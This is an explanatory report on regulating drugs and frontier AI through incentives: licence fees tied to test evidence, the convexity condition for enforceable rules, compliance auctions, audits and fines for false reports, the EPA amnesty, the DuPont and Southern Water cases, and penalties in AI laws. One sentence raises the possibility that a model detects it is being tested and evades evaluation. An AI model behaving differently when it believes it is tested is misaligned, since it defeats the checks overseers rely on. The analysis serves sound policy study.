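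The regulator does not need to know how many companies have bad products. Bates and colleagues prove that a contract gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome if and only if no company with a bad product can expect to profit from it. If such companies could profit, in the worst case a very large number of them would take part. The result also holds when companies dislike risk, although some with good products may then stay away too.

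Bates and colleagues also calculated whether a company could profit by submitting a placebo to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming its trials cost $50 million in total.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
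| Success in one stricter trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | about 0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not.

These calculations became more pressing in February 2026, when the FDA made one main trial, plus supporting evidence, its default requirement for approval. FDA officials Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They put the chance that an inert substance passes at 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two, and the cost of a trial at $30 million to $150 million. On those figures, a firm that runs one trial of an inert drug profits on average if approval is worth more than $1.2 billion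 to $6 billion, depending on the trial's cost. With two trials, approval would have to be worth at least $100 billion.

Prasad and Makary reply that companies no longer test inert substances, because laboratory work now shows whether a drug has a plausible mechanism. They add that a second trial does not fix a badly designed first one. Both points have merit, and the supporting evidence should push the real chance below 250 in 10,000. But the quality of drugs submitted in the past is weak evidence about future ones, because a looser standard makes weaker drugs worth submitting. The change is also less abrupt than it sounds, since Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals had most often rested on a single study since 2017.

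A test can also be too strict. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let the company choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. They define the critical significance threshold as the one at which a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments would break even. A stricter threshold doesn't keep out more bad drugs, because their makers already stay away, but it deters companies with good drugs and small markets. Using public data, they find that the customary 5% threshold suits drugs with roughly median revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%.

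Hossain and colleagues are less worried than Bates and colleagues partly because they count a larger stake. They include research and development, which brings the median fixed cost of a cancer drug to about $650 million. But a company whose drug has done poorly in the laboratory has already spent its research and development money. Only the cost of the trial should affect its decision to run one anyway, so the smaller stake is a better guide to how tempted it would be.

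Companies may also watch the results arrive and stop when they look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts for this case. They use a running score that averages at most 1 for a bad product, whenever the company chooses to stop. The chance that such a score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. The regulator can therefore promise a reward r₁ when the score first reaches a₁, r₂ when it reaches a₂, and so on, provided that

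r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C,

where C is the entry cost. For a fee of $10 million, it could allow $50 million of sales when the score reaches 10 and another $250 million when it reaches 50, because 50/10 + 250/50 = 10. The company can run as many tests as it likes, but every result has to count towards the score. In the earlier example with ten attempts, the developer could discard nine failures.

### Rules that no licence can enforce

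Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* which AI rules a regulator could enforce this way. In their model, a provider pays a fee C and picks a licence π from those on offer. The licence caps the provider's earnings at π(z), which depends on the evidence z from tests of its system and cannot exceed R. The regulator sees only how the system behaves, not how it works inside.

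Let P be the probability distribution of the evidence that a provider's system generates, and let P₀ be the set of distributions that break the rule. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to stay out and every compliant one to enter:

- if P is in P₀, then E_P[π(Z)] ≤ C for every licence on offer;
- if P is not in P₀, then E_P[π(Z)] > C for at least one licence.

Singh and colleagues prove that a set of licences can achieve both if and only if P₀ is closed and convex. *Convex* means that any mixture of two failing systems also fails. If P and Q are in P₀, so is λP + (1 − λ)Q for every λ between 0 and 1. *Closed* means roughly that borderline cases fail, so a rule should require a score above 90% rather than at least 90%.

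Convexity is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a rule requires a system to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 90% in cybersecurity. A provider has two models that both fail, and it sends each request to one of them at random.

| System | Refusals in biology | Refusals in cybersecurity | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 84% | No |
| Model B | 84% | 100% | No |
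| A or B at random | 92% | 92% | Yes |

The provider now complies without having improved either model. If the evidence is a single request and its answer, the expected value of any licence for the mixture is the average of its values for A and B. Suppose the fee is $10 million. If a licence is worth no more than $10 million with either A or B, it is worth no more than that with the mixture, so a provider using the mixture stays out even though it complies. If a licence were worth $12 million with the mixture, it would be worth at least $12 million with A or B, and a provider using that failing model would enter.

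Checklists usually have this problem. A system fails a checklist if it fails any item, so P₀ is the union of the sets of systems that fail each item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. Rules about a system's worst result across groups of people have the same problem. A rule that sets a minimum score avoids it only if mixing two systems never produces a higher score than the better of the two. In the example, the lower of the two refusal rates is 84% for each model but 92% for the mixture.

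The regulator could treat the mixture as failing too, by extending the prohibited set to its *convex hull*, which contains every mixture of failing systems. That would exclude A and B, but also a single well-built model that refuses 92% of requests in both areas, because its evidence would look the same as the mixture's. Alternatively, the regulator could require an average above 92%. A, B and the mixture would all fail, but a model that refused 100% in biology and 85% in cybersecurity would pass. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so it is a poor test if weakness in either area could cause a disaster.

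A larger test makes the problem less severe than the theorem suggests. If the regulator sends 1,000 requests in each area, model A will refuse about 840 of those in cybersecurity and the mixture about 920. A licence that requires more than 900 refusals in each area would deter providers of A or B alone, while the mixture would nearly always pass. The theorem still applies to the evidence as a whole, so a provider that tosses a coin once and submits either A or B gains nothing. But the regulator may not want to license the mixture, since an attacker who keeps repeating a cybersecurity request will soon reach model A.

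Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, the regulator prohibited three patterns of results, and a provider mixed them in equal parts. The regulator granted a licence when it checked the evidence against each pattern separately, but not when it checked against all their mixtures.

The second experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could score well by relying on the background. To exclude such models, the regulator charged a fee of 15 and capped licences at 250. A model trained to do well on its worst group of images reached the cap, while a conventionally trained one never earned back the fee. The difference came mainly from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

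The third experiment simulated providers whose systems favoured one group over another. The rule allowed a gap of less than 0.6 between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Providers with a gap of 0.5 complied but did not enter, and compliant providers began to enter only when the gap was down to about 0.45. The regulator's statistic overstated the gap, averaging 0.58 for a provider whose true gap was 0.5, so the evidence in that provider's favour built up slowly.

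The experiments confirm that the mathematics works on small systems when the regulator can describe what it prohibits. They do not test how companies would behave, because the researchers assigned the providers' strategies.

### An auction for safer models

A pass mark gives a developer no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2026) proposes making developers compete. The regulator bars any model that scores below a minimum level of compliance, pairs the rest at random, and rewards the developer of the better model in each pair with a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Because a developer cannot recover what it spent on making its model safer, the paper treats this as an *all-pay auction*, in which losers pay their bids too.

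Let p be the cost of reaching the minimum, v the value of the premium to a particular developer, and F(v) the share of competitors who value it less. The developer's best spending is

p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

Suppose developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between 0 and $20 million. The formula then gives p + v²/40, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the premium at $10 million spends an extra $2.5 million, and one that values it at $20 million spends an extra $10 million. The developer with the $10 million value wins half the time, so it gains $2.5 million on average after the extra spending. That gain also attracts some developers whose cost of complying exceeds the value of the licence alone.

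In simulations, Bornstein and colleagues found that the auction raised participation by up to 15% and spending on compliance by up to 20%, compared with a pass mark alone. These figures depend on the values the researchers assumed for developers, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The auction assumes that the regulator and the developer test on the same kind of data, that a single number can express compliance, and that a higher number always costs more to achieve. To support the last assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers with increasing shares of minority faces. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting more data costs money, but a developer might also raise its score cheaply by training on questions like those in the test. The auction would then reward the developer that was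 best at preparing for the test. It also relies on the regulator's own measurement of compliance, so it can get more effort out of developers but does little to reveal facts that only they know.

### Whether the assumptions hold for frontier AI

A fee separates safe from unsafe models only if the regulator knows roughly how often unsafe ones pass. In a drug trial, randomly assigning patients to the drug or a placebo lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug will succeed by luck. AI regulators have no comparable placebo. If approval is worth $100 million to a developer and the regulator believes that unsafe models pass 10% of the time, it might set a fee of $20 million. If they actually pass 40% of the time, the developer of an unsafe model expects to gain $20 million by paying the fee and taking the test.

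The assumption is more reasonable for narrow claims that outsiders can test repeatedly. For example, Chugg and colleagues cite work by Velasevic and others on contracts that protect customers of AI services from a provider that secretly substitutes a worse model. Customers can keep sampling the service and compare it with a clear standard.

The evidence must also come from the system the developer will release, tested under conditions the developer does not choose. If a developer can rehearse in private, charging for each official attempt will not stop it from retrying, because it will pay the fee only once it has a version that passes. New questions would help if the developer had only memorized old ones, but they would help less if the model could detect that it was being tested. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that firms may pass a narrow test while their systems keep harmful abilities.

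The required stake can also be very large. If a licence were worth $10 billion and unsafe models passed 10% of the time, the fee would have to exceed $1 billion. To keep the fee at $10 million, the regulator would need a test that unsafe models passed less than once in 1,000 attempts. The regulator also has to know what the licence is worth, which is itself private information. The cap that Bates and colleagues propose avoids this problem, and a regulator could apply it by limiting the number of customers a model can have until there is more evidence. But a cap on sales does not limit the damage that one customer could do with a dangerous model, and it does not constrain a developer that profits from using the model internally.

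Large fees favour large companies. A start-up with a safe model might be unable to raise $60 million, or unwilling to risk it on a test that safe models fail 5% of the time. Singh and colleagues warn that shifting the burden of proof to providers could entrench well-funded incumbents.

Like liability, a fee does little to deter a developer that sincerely underestimates the danger. If the developer believes its unsafe model is 90% likely to be safe, it values entry at 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = $86.5 million and will pay almost any fee in the original range. Its willingness to pay shows only how confident it is, although the model may still fail the test.

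The scheme works worst for rare harms. Suppose an unsafe model gives catastrophic help once in 100,000 dangerous requests, and the regulator tests it on 1,000. The model has a 99% chance of passing, while a safe model always passes. Only a fee between $99 million and $100 million would deter the unsafe model's developer without deterring a safe model's developer, and it would take nearly all of the licence's value from the latter. Making the developer or its insurer pay for later harm would add a stake that does not depend on the test, but that stake would be limited to what they can pay.

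## Audits and penalties for false reports

Entry fees and deposits work only if someone tests every product. A regulator can avoid much of that work by accepting what firms report, checking some of the reports, and fining firms whose reports turn out to be false. An *audit* is a costly check of a report against the facts, whether by the regulator or someone else.

The standard analysis comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by obeying it. Someone who gains Y from an offence, and pays a fine f if convicted, has an expected utility of

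p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction and U measures how much the person values each sum of money. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to Y − p × f.

In the release example, the developer of an unsafe model gains $100 million if it says "safe" and the regulator believes it. Suppose an audit before release catches the lie with probability p, and the regulator then blocks the model and imposes a fine of F million dollars. Lying earns the developer (1 − p) × 100 − p × F on average, and honesty earns it nothing. Lying therefore does not pay if

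F ≥ 100 × (1 − p) / p.

If audits catch one lie in five, the fine must be at least $400 million to deter lying. It must be larger if the audit comes after release, because the developer has already made its $100 million.

| Chance of catching a lie | Fine needed if caught before release | Fine needed if caught after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9,900 million | $10,000 million |
| 10% | $900 million | $1,000 million |
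| 20% | $400 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |
| 90% | $11 million | $111 million |
| 99% | $1 million | $101 million |

If the law caps the fine at $1 million, audits before release have to catch about 99% of lies to deter the developer from lying. Audits after release would not deter it even if they caught every lie.

The chance of catching a lie is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognizes the lie. If auditors miss 60% of unsafe models, a regulator that audits every report still catches only 40% of lies and needs a fine of $150 million to deter lying. Extra funding lets the regulator audit more reports, but it may not produce a test that detects the danger.

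Becker observed that fines are cheaper than detection. A regulator that halves its audits and roughly doubles its fines saves money and deters a risk-neutral firm just as well. Becker also gave reasons not to rely on rare audits and enormous fines. Offenders who like taking risks respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Large fines also make mistakes expensive. If audits wrongly accuse 1% of honest developers, a $900 million fine costs honest developers an average of $9 million each, while a $100 million fine costs them $1 million each.

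### Choosing which reports to check

In Robert Townsend's 1979 theory of *costly state verification*, a lender must pay for an inspection to find out what a borrower's business earned. According to *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), the best contract resembles ordinary debt, and the lender inspects only when the borrower reports a low income. Suppose a borrower owes $50,000. If it pays in full, the lender doesn't need to know whether the business made $60,000 or $90,000. If it says it made only $30,000, the lender inspects the books and takes whatever the business made. The borrower gains nothing by understating its income, and the lender pays for an inspection only when the business does badly.

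The regulator in the release example can likewise accept "unsafe" without an audit and audit only developers that answer "safe". This saves less auditing than it does for a lender, because most borrowers repay and so avoid an audit, whereas 80% of honest developers would say "safe" and so be subject to one.

Auditing a random sample of "safe" reports costs less than auditing all of them. With a fine of $400 million and an auditor who never misses a lie, the regulator needs to check only one "safe" report in five. If 80% of models are reported safe and each audit costs $10 million, the average cost per model is 0.8 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1.6 million, compared with $8 million for auditing every "safe" report.

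In 1984, David Baron and David Besanko introduced random audits into the Baron–Myerson model of utility regulation. In the earlier example, a firm with a unit cost of £20 could make £1,200 million by claiming a cost of £40 and charging that price. Suppose the regulator audits 30% of high-cost claims and fines a firm £2,000 million for a false one. The expected fine is £600 million, so the regulator has to leave an honest low-cost firm a profit of £600 million instead of £1,200 million. A fine of £4,000 million would remove the information rent altogether, and the regulator would then have no reason to set the high-cost firm's price above its cost.

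### The difficulty of promising random audits

Random audits deter lying only if firms believe the regulator will carry them out. If this works and every developer tells the truth, the regulator spends $10 million on each audit and never finds a false report. A finance ministry will eventually question the expense, and once the audits stop, developers can lie without risking an audit.

A regulator that cannot commit to audits in advance will audit only when it expects an audit to be worth the money. Keeping an unsafe model off the market saves society $200 million, so a $10 million audit is worthwhile only if at least 5% of "safe" reports are false. In equilibrium exactly 5% are false, so about 21% of developers with unsafe models lie. Society then gets about $71.6 million per model. If the regulator could make a binding promise to audit one "safe" report in five, society would get 80 − 1.6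 = $78.4 million.

Ahmadzadeh gives several reasons why a regulator's promise to inspect at random is hard to keep. A court cannot easily tell whether the regulator has broken it, and politicians may object to a policy that looks wasteful or lenient after the fact. A regulator that deals with many firms over many years can build a reputation for keeping its word, but only if conditions are reasonably stable.

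Ahmadzadeh's model concerns a regulator that sets pollution limits, cannot pay or fine firms, and does not know how cleanly each can operate. If the regulator can commit in advance to both its inspections and the limits that follow, it inspects some firms at random and gives those that told the truth a looser limit than they would have had without an inspection. Only honest firms can get this looser limit, which gives firms a reason to tell the truth. But once an inspection has confirmed that a firm could meet a strict limit, the regulator will be tempted to impose one.

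If the regulator can commit only to its standards, random inspection no longer helps it. Its best policy for each kind of report is either to always inspect or to never inspect. It can make its inspections credible by promising to set an impossibly strict limit for any firm it should have inspected but did not. The firm would then refuse to operate, so the regulator would gain nothing by skipping the inspection.

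The equivalent for AI is a rule that no model gets a licence without an audit. In the release example, this would cost $8 million per model and leave society with $72 million. That is well below the $78.4 million from credible random audits, but slightly more than from random audits that are not credible.

### Leniency for firms that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can offer lower fines to firms that confess without weakening deterrence. Suppose a firm has broken a reporting rule and faces a 20% chance of a $400 million fine. If it keeps quiet, it will pay $80 million on average, so it will confess if the fine for confessing is $79 million. Breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before, because the firm saves only $1 million on average. The regulator no longer has to investigate that firm, and the firm knows what it will pay.

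The discount for confessing has to match the real chance of being caught. If the firm thinks that chance is 1%, staying silent costs it $4 million on average, so it will not pay $79 million to confess.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried leniency on a large scale in the 1990s. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell EPA immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), EPA complained that some companies were discounting serious findings, such as tumours in animals, after weighing them against other evidence. Companies said EPA's very high fines discouraged them from searching their old files.

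EPA therefore offered companies fixed penalties for studies they had failed to report. Companies that signed up between February and May 1991 would search their files and pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other. No company would pay more than $1 million in total, so one that reached the cap could submit its remaining studies at no extra charge. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that didn't join. It also kept the right to impose ordinary penalties if a participant wrongly decided that a study was not reportable.

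The original terms treated every submission as a violation of the law. EPA changed the terms in April 1991 so that companies neither admitted nor denied a violation.

By 1996, EPA had reached settlements with 123 companies, and the programme had brought in more than 10,000 studies and reports that had stayed in company files under ordinary enforcement. For comparison, the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts all substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000. Several companies paid the full $1 million, so at EPA's rates per study each must have submitted at least 67 studies, or at least 167 if none concerned humans.

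Much of the response was probably due to the certainty of the terms. In a later survey of companies that had reported their own violations, one told EPA that there was a "good chance we would not be caught" if it stayed silent. It said it had wanted to comply, but that reporting might have been too expensive without a guaranteed reduction in the fine.

Leniency can also encourage companies to break the rules and then confess. In 1995, EPA adopted a general policy of leniency toward companies that found and disclosed their own violations. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that caused actual harm, required companies to correct the problem quickly, and did not let them keep a competitive advantage gained by delaying spending on compliance.

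### DuPont's missing studies

The chemical company DuPont joined the amnesty and settled under it in October 1996, but it did not hand over its 1981 finding that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, passed from pregnant workers to their babies. EPA's head of enforcement, Nakayama (2005), wrote in the memo *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* that the agency had previously had such data only from laboratory animals.

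EPA learned of the result in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company over contaminated drinking water. DuPont had kept it from EPA for nearly 20 years. When EPA asked in 1997 for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, DuPont left out the 1981 data. Amnesties and written requests both recover only what companies choose to disclose.

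The maximum fine for withholding the 1981 result was $183.8 million, at $25,000 a day, later raised to $27,500. EPA doubted it could collect that much. If a judge had decided that the missing data did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the maximum would have fallen to about $6.1 million. If the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been $16.6 million.

The amnesty had also weakened another of EPA's claims, that DuPont had failed to report contaminated tap water. EPA had issued so many waivers and amendments while running the programme that the judge had trouble working out what DuPont still had to report. Nakayama acknowledged that EPA might have recovered nothing on that claim.

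DuPont settled all eight alleged violations in December 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under an environmental law. It was less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data alone. The F in the deterrence condition is the penalty a firm expects to pay after any litigation or settlement, which can be far below the statutory maximum.

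Nakayama's memo also says that the penalty was much larger than the economic benefit of DuPont's four main violations, as EPA usually calculates that benefit for breaches of reporting duties. A better measure for deterrence would be what DuPont stood to lose if regulators had known about the 1981 result and acted on it. That could have been a large sum, because the company had used PFOA since 1951.

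The case brought in more information. Nakayama reported a significant increase in submissions from industry after EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. DuPont submitted another 176 rat studies in 2006, and EPA decided it should have reported 57 of them earlier. The company paid $3.3 million for these in December 2010, or about $58,000 per study, compared with $6,000 under the amnesty. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, DuPont's spokesman said EPA had learned during the earlier case that the company was using the wrong criteria to decide what to report. EPA might never have learned this without Bilott's lawsuit.

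### Southern Water's missing samples

Southern Water, which treats sewage in the south-east of England, had to sample its own treated wastewater and report the results. Between 2010 and 2017, it manipulated the sampling. Staff made sure no water was leaving a treatment works when a sample was due, sometimes by taking the wastewater away in tankers. This made the works appear to perform better than they did, and the company avoided the penalties that its price controls set for poor performance.

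Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, announced a £126 million settlement in 2019. It consisted of a £3 million fine and £123 million in rebates to customers. About £90 million of this simply returned the penalties that Southern Water had avoided, which left about £35 million as punishment. If the company expected to repay its gain and £35 million more when caught, misreporting would have been unprofitable only if the chance of being caught was at least

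90 / (90 + 35) = 72%.

In 2021, a court fined the company another £90 million for illegally discharging sewage. Including that fine lowers the figure to about 42%, which is still a high detection rate for a regulator that relies on companies to take their own samples. The manipulation lasted seven years.

Ofwat and the Environment Agency opened investigations across the whole water industry in November 2021. Several companies had told them that newly installed monitors were revealing possible illegal sewage releases that years of self-reporting had not.

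### How many false reports go unnoticed

The DuPont and Southern Water cases are known because someone caught the firms. A regulator cannot tell from such cases how often it misses a false report. If it catches ten liars a year, it could be catching ten out of 11 or ten out of 1,000. To find out, it has to check firms that it does not suspect.

EPA did something close to this for its Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of industrial pollution. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) describes a survey in which EPA visited sites to check their 1996 reports. Facilities had correctly reported 88% of the chemicals that exceeded the reporting threshold, but had understated some air releases and waste transfers by as much as half.

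Reporting was much worse than average for some substances. Companies were reporting only 60% of the nitrate compounds they should have, according to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*. The agency persuaded nearly 600 companies to audit more than 1,000 facilities in return for small penalties of about $2,400 per company. Reporting rose to 98%, and companies disclosed 420 million pounds of nitrates that had been missing from the register.

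An AI regulator could also audit a random sample of developers' evaluation reports in full, but it would learn more slowly because there are few frontier developers. If they file ten reports a year and 12% of reports are false, a random audit of three has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a false one.

### Penalties in AI law

The European Union, California and New York have all set penalties for frontier developers that give false information or fail to provide what the law requires.

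| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | Treatment of honest mistakes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests; refusing it documents or access to a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines only for intentional or negligent breaches | August 2, 2026 |
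| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's own safety framework; missing documents and incident reports | $1 million per violation | Exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Largely follows California | January 1, 2027 |

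Illinois has a similar law, which also requires independent audits. California's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can seek them in court. In the EU, developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the AI Act.

None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model, so a regulator would usually discover a false statement after release. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million. That fine would deter a lie worth $100 million to the developer if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount was at least one in three. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation could deter such a lie only if a court counted at least 100 separate violations.

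This comparison is somewhat unfair to California, because SB 53 does not ban unsafe models, so a developer that honestly reports a bad result may still release its model. By lying, the developer keeps the customers and reputation it would have lost by telling the truth, and these may be worth much less than $100 million. But even if telling the truth would cost it only $5 million, a single $1 million fine is too small to deter lying.

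In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that its wording on this point was ambiguous.

US federal regulators are relying on older consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive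 business practices, which covers misleading statements even if no AI law required the company to make them.

A subpoena makes a lie easier to catch, because investigators can compare a company's public statements with its internal records. The FTC's power to punish is weaker, since it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company violates that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

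### Where fines stop working

A fine, like liability, cannot take more than the firm has. If a developer would gain $100 million from an undetected lie but has only $60 million to lose, audits before release have to catch at least 100 / (100 + 60) = 62.5% of lies to deter lying, however large the fine. Regulators may also choose not to bankrupt a firm. Even in its amnesty, EPA agreed to consider whether a company could afford the penalties and stay in business.

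Fines also require a statement that someone can prove false. "Our safeguards are robust" would be very hard to disprove, but an auditor can check "Fewer than 1% of 10,000 attacks got past our safeguards" against the records. The second statement is therefore riskier for the developer, and a penalty for false statements gives the developer a reason to prefer the first. A regulator can counter this by specifying which figures a report must contain and how to calculate them. It also has to penalize missing figures, though a penalty tied to test results may discourage some firms from testing at all.

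Duties to report can be vague too. DuPont was prepared to argue that its 1981 data merely confirmed what animal studies had shown and did not establish a substantial risk. In its 2026 *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, EPA quotes 3M as calling many aspects of the guidance on the same rule ambiguous, and agrees that the guidance is due for an update. A good-faith exception makes an unclear rule harder to enforce, because a company can defend a wrong answer as a reasonable reading of the rule. Without the exception, though, developers could be punished for honest forecasts about models that nobody fully understands.

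Requiring executives to certify reports personally may discourage false reporting regardless of the size of the fine. EPA's amnesty required a senior official at each company to certify that the company's final report was true, accurate and complete. An executive who must personally sign a statement may ask more questions about it, and a colleague who knows it is false has something specific to report.

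Regulators can also withdraw a firm's permission to operate. Under a policy dating from 1991, the FDA suspends its review of applications from a company that has submitted unreliable data until the company shows that its data can be trusted. In 2009 it applied this policy to a factory owned by the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, which could then no longer win new approvals based on data from that site.

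The threat of losing future approvals works like a larger fine. Suppose an AI developer expects to earn $399 million from later models, and would lose this if the regulator caught it lying. A $1 million fine brings the total at stake to $400 million, so catching one lie in five before release is enough to deter the developer. The threat means little to a developer that has no later models planned. A very large developer may also doubt that the regulator would carry it out, because hospitals, banks and government departments may depend on its models by the time the lie is discovered.

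## Withholding results and choosing not to test

A fine for false statements does not penalize a firm for staying silent. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that silence would not help the firm anyway if the evidence is hard, meaning that the firm can withhold it but not forge it. This result is called *unraveling*.

Suppose a regulator lets an AI developer serve more customers the safer it believes the developer's model is. A licence is worth $90 million to a developer whose model is high-safety, $60 million for medium safety and $30 million for low. The three levels are equally common, and every developer has a test log that shows its model's level. When the regulator is unsure of the level, it grants a licence worth the average of the possible values.

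If nobody shows a log, every developer gets $60 million. The developer of a high-safety model shows its log because that gets it $90 million. The regulator then knows that the remaining models have medium or low safety, and it grants their developers the average of those two licences, $45 million. The developer of a medium-safety model can get $60 million by showing its log, so it shows its log too. Only developers of low-safety models stay silent. The regulator has now learned every model's safety level without requiring disclosure, and it gives these developers $30 million.

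Vague statements don't help the firm either. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples who may not lie but may say "at least six". Buyers should assume the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". More generally, if sellers of two different qualities made the same statement, buyers would pay both the same price, which would be no more than the average value of the two products. The better seller would then earn more by revealing its quality, so sellers of different qualities can't end up making the same statement.

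In the release example, developers of safe models would show clean logs and the regulator would block everyone else. Society would get the full $80 million per model without entry fees or random audits.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets and list the conditions unraveling requires. Firms must know their own quality, and quality must lie on a single scale. Disclosure must be free and must not set off a price war between rivals. All customers must value quality, know how it varies across the market, and draw the right conclusion from a firm's silence.

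The assumption that fails most often in regulation is that everyone knows the firm has the evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or doesn't have one.

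Suppose the licence example has six developers, two at each level of safety. At each level, one has a test log and the other never ran the test but cannot prove that it didn't. The developers with good and middling logs show them. The one with a bad log stays silent, as do the three with no log, and their four licences average (90 + 60 + 30 + 30) / 4 = $52.5 million. The developer with the bad log gains $22.5 million by passing as untested.

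If nine developers in ten had logs, silence would bring only $37.5 million. A regulator can therefore make silence less attractive by finding out who has run tests, even if it never sees the results. Dye similarly finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

Disclosure may also be expensive. If showing a log costs $20 million, the developer of a medium-safety model would net $40 million by showing it and $45 million by staying silent, so only developers of the safest models disclose. For AI developers the cost is mostly indirect, since a full transcript may reveal trade secrets or teach readers how to break the safeguards. Dranove and Jin cite Boyan Jovanovic's finding that forcing firms to disclose is wasteful when cost is the only reason for their silence. That conclusion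 is less convincing for dangerous products, because the information may prevent harm to people outside the market.

| Situation | Who with a log stays silent | Value of a silent developer's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | Low safety | $30 million |
| Half of developers have no log | Low safety | $52.5 million |
| Showing the log costs $20 million | Medium and low safety | $45 million |
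| The regulator draws no conclusion from silence | Low safety, and perhaps medium | $60 million |

Even a firm with good results may withhold them. Dranove and Jin mention sellers who fear that publishing one good score will oblige them to publish the next, which may be worse. They also explain that no cigarette maker wanted to advertise its brand as less harmful than others because the comparison would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes are harmful. An AI developer could have both worries about publishing how often its model helps with dangerous requests.

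### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it or leave the report blank. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one. Players showed favourable numbers but usually withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of blank reports unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. On average, the players who left reports blank had accurately predicted this lack of suspicion.

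Film studios benefit from the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that films American distributors withheld from critics before release earned significantly more at the box office than comparable films that critics had reviewed. Some cinemagoers evidently did not take the lack of reviews as a sign of poor quality. Similarly, before US law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, low-fat salad dressings carried them and most fattier ones did not. Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost market share once every bottle had a label, so shoppers had not already assumed the worst about the unlabelled ones.

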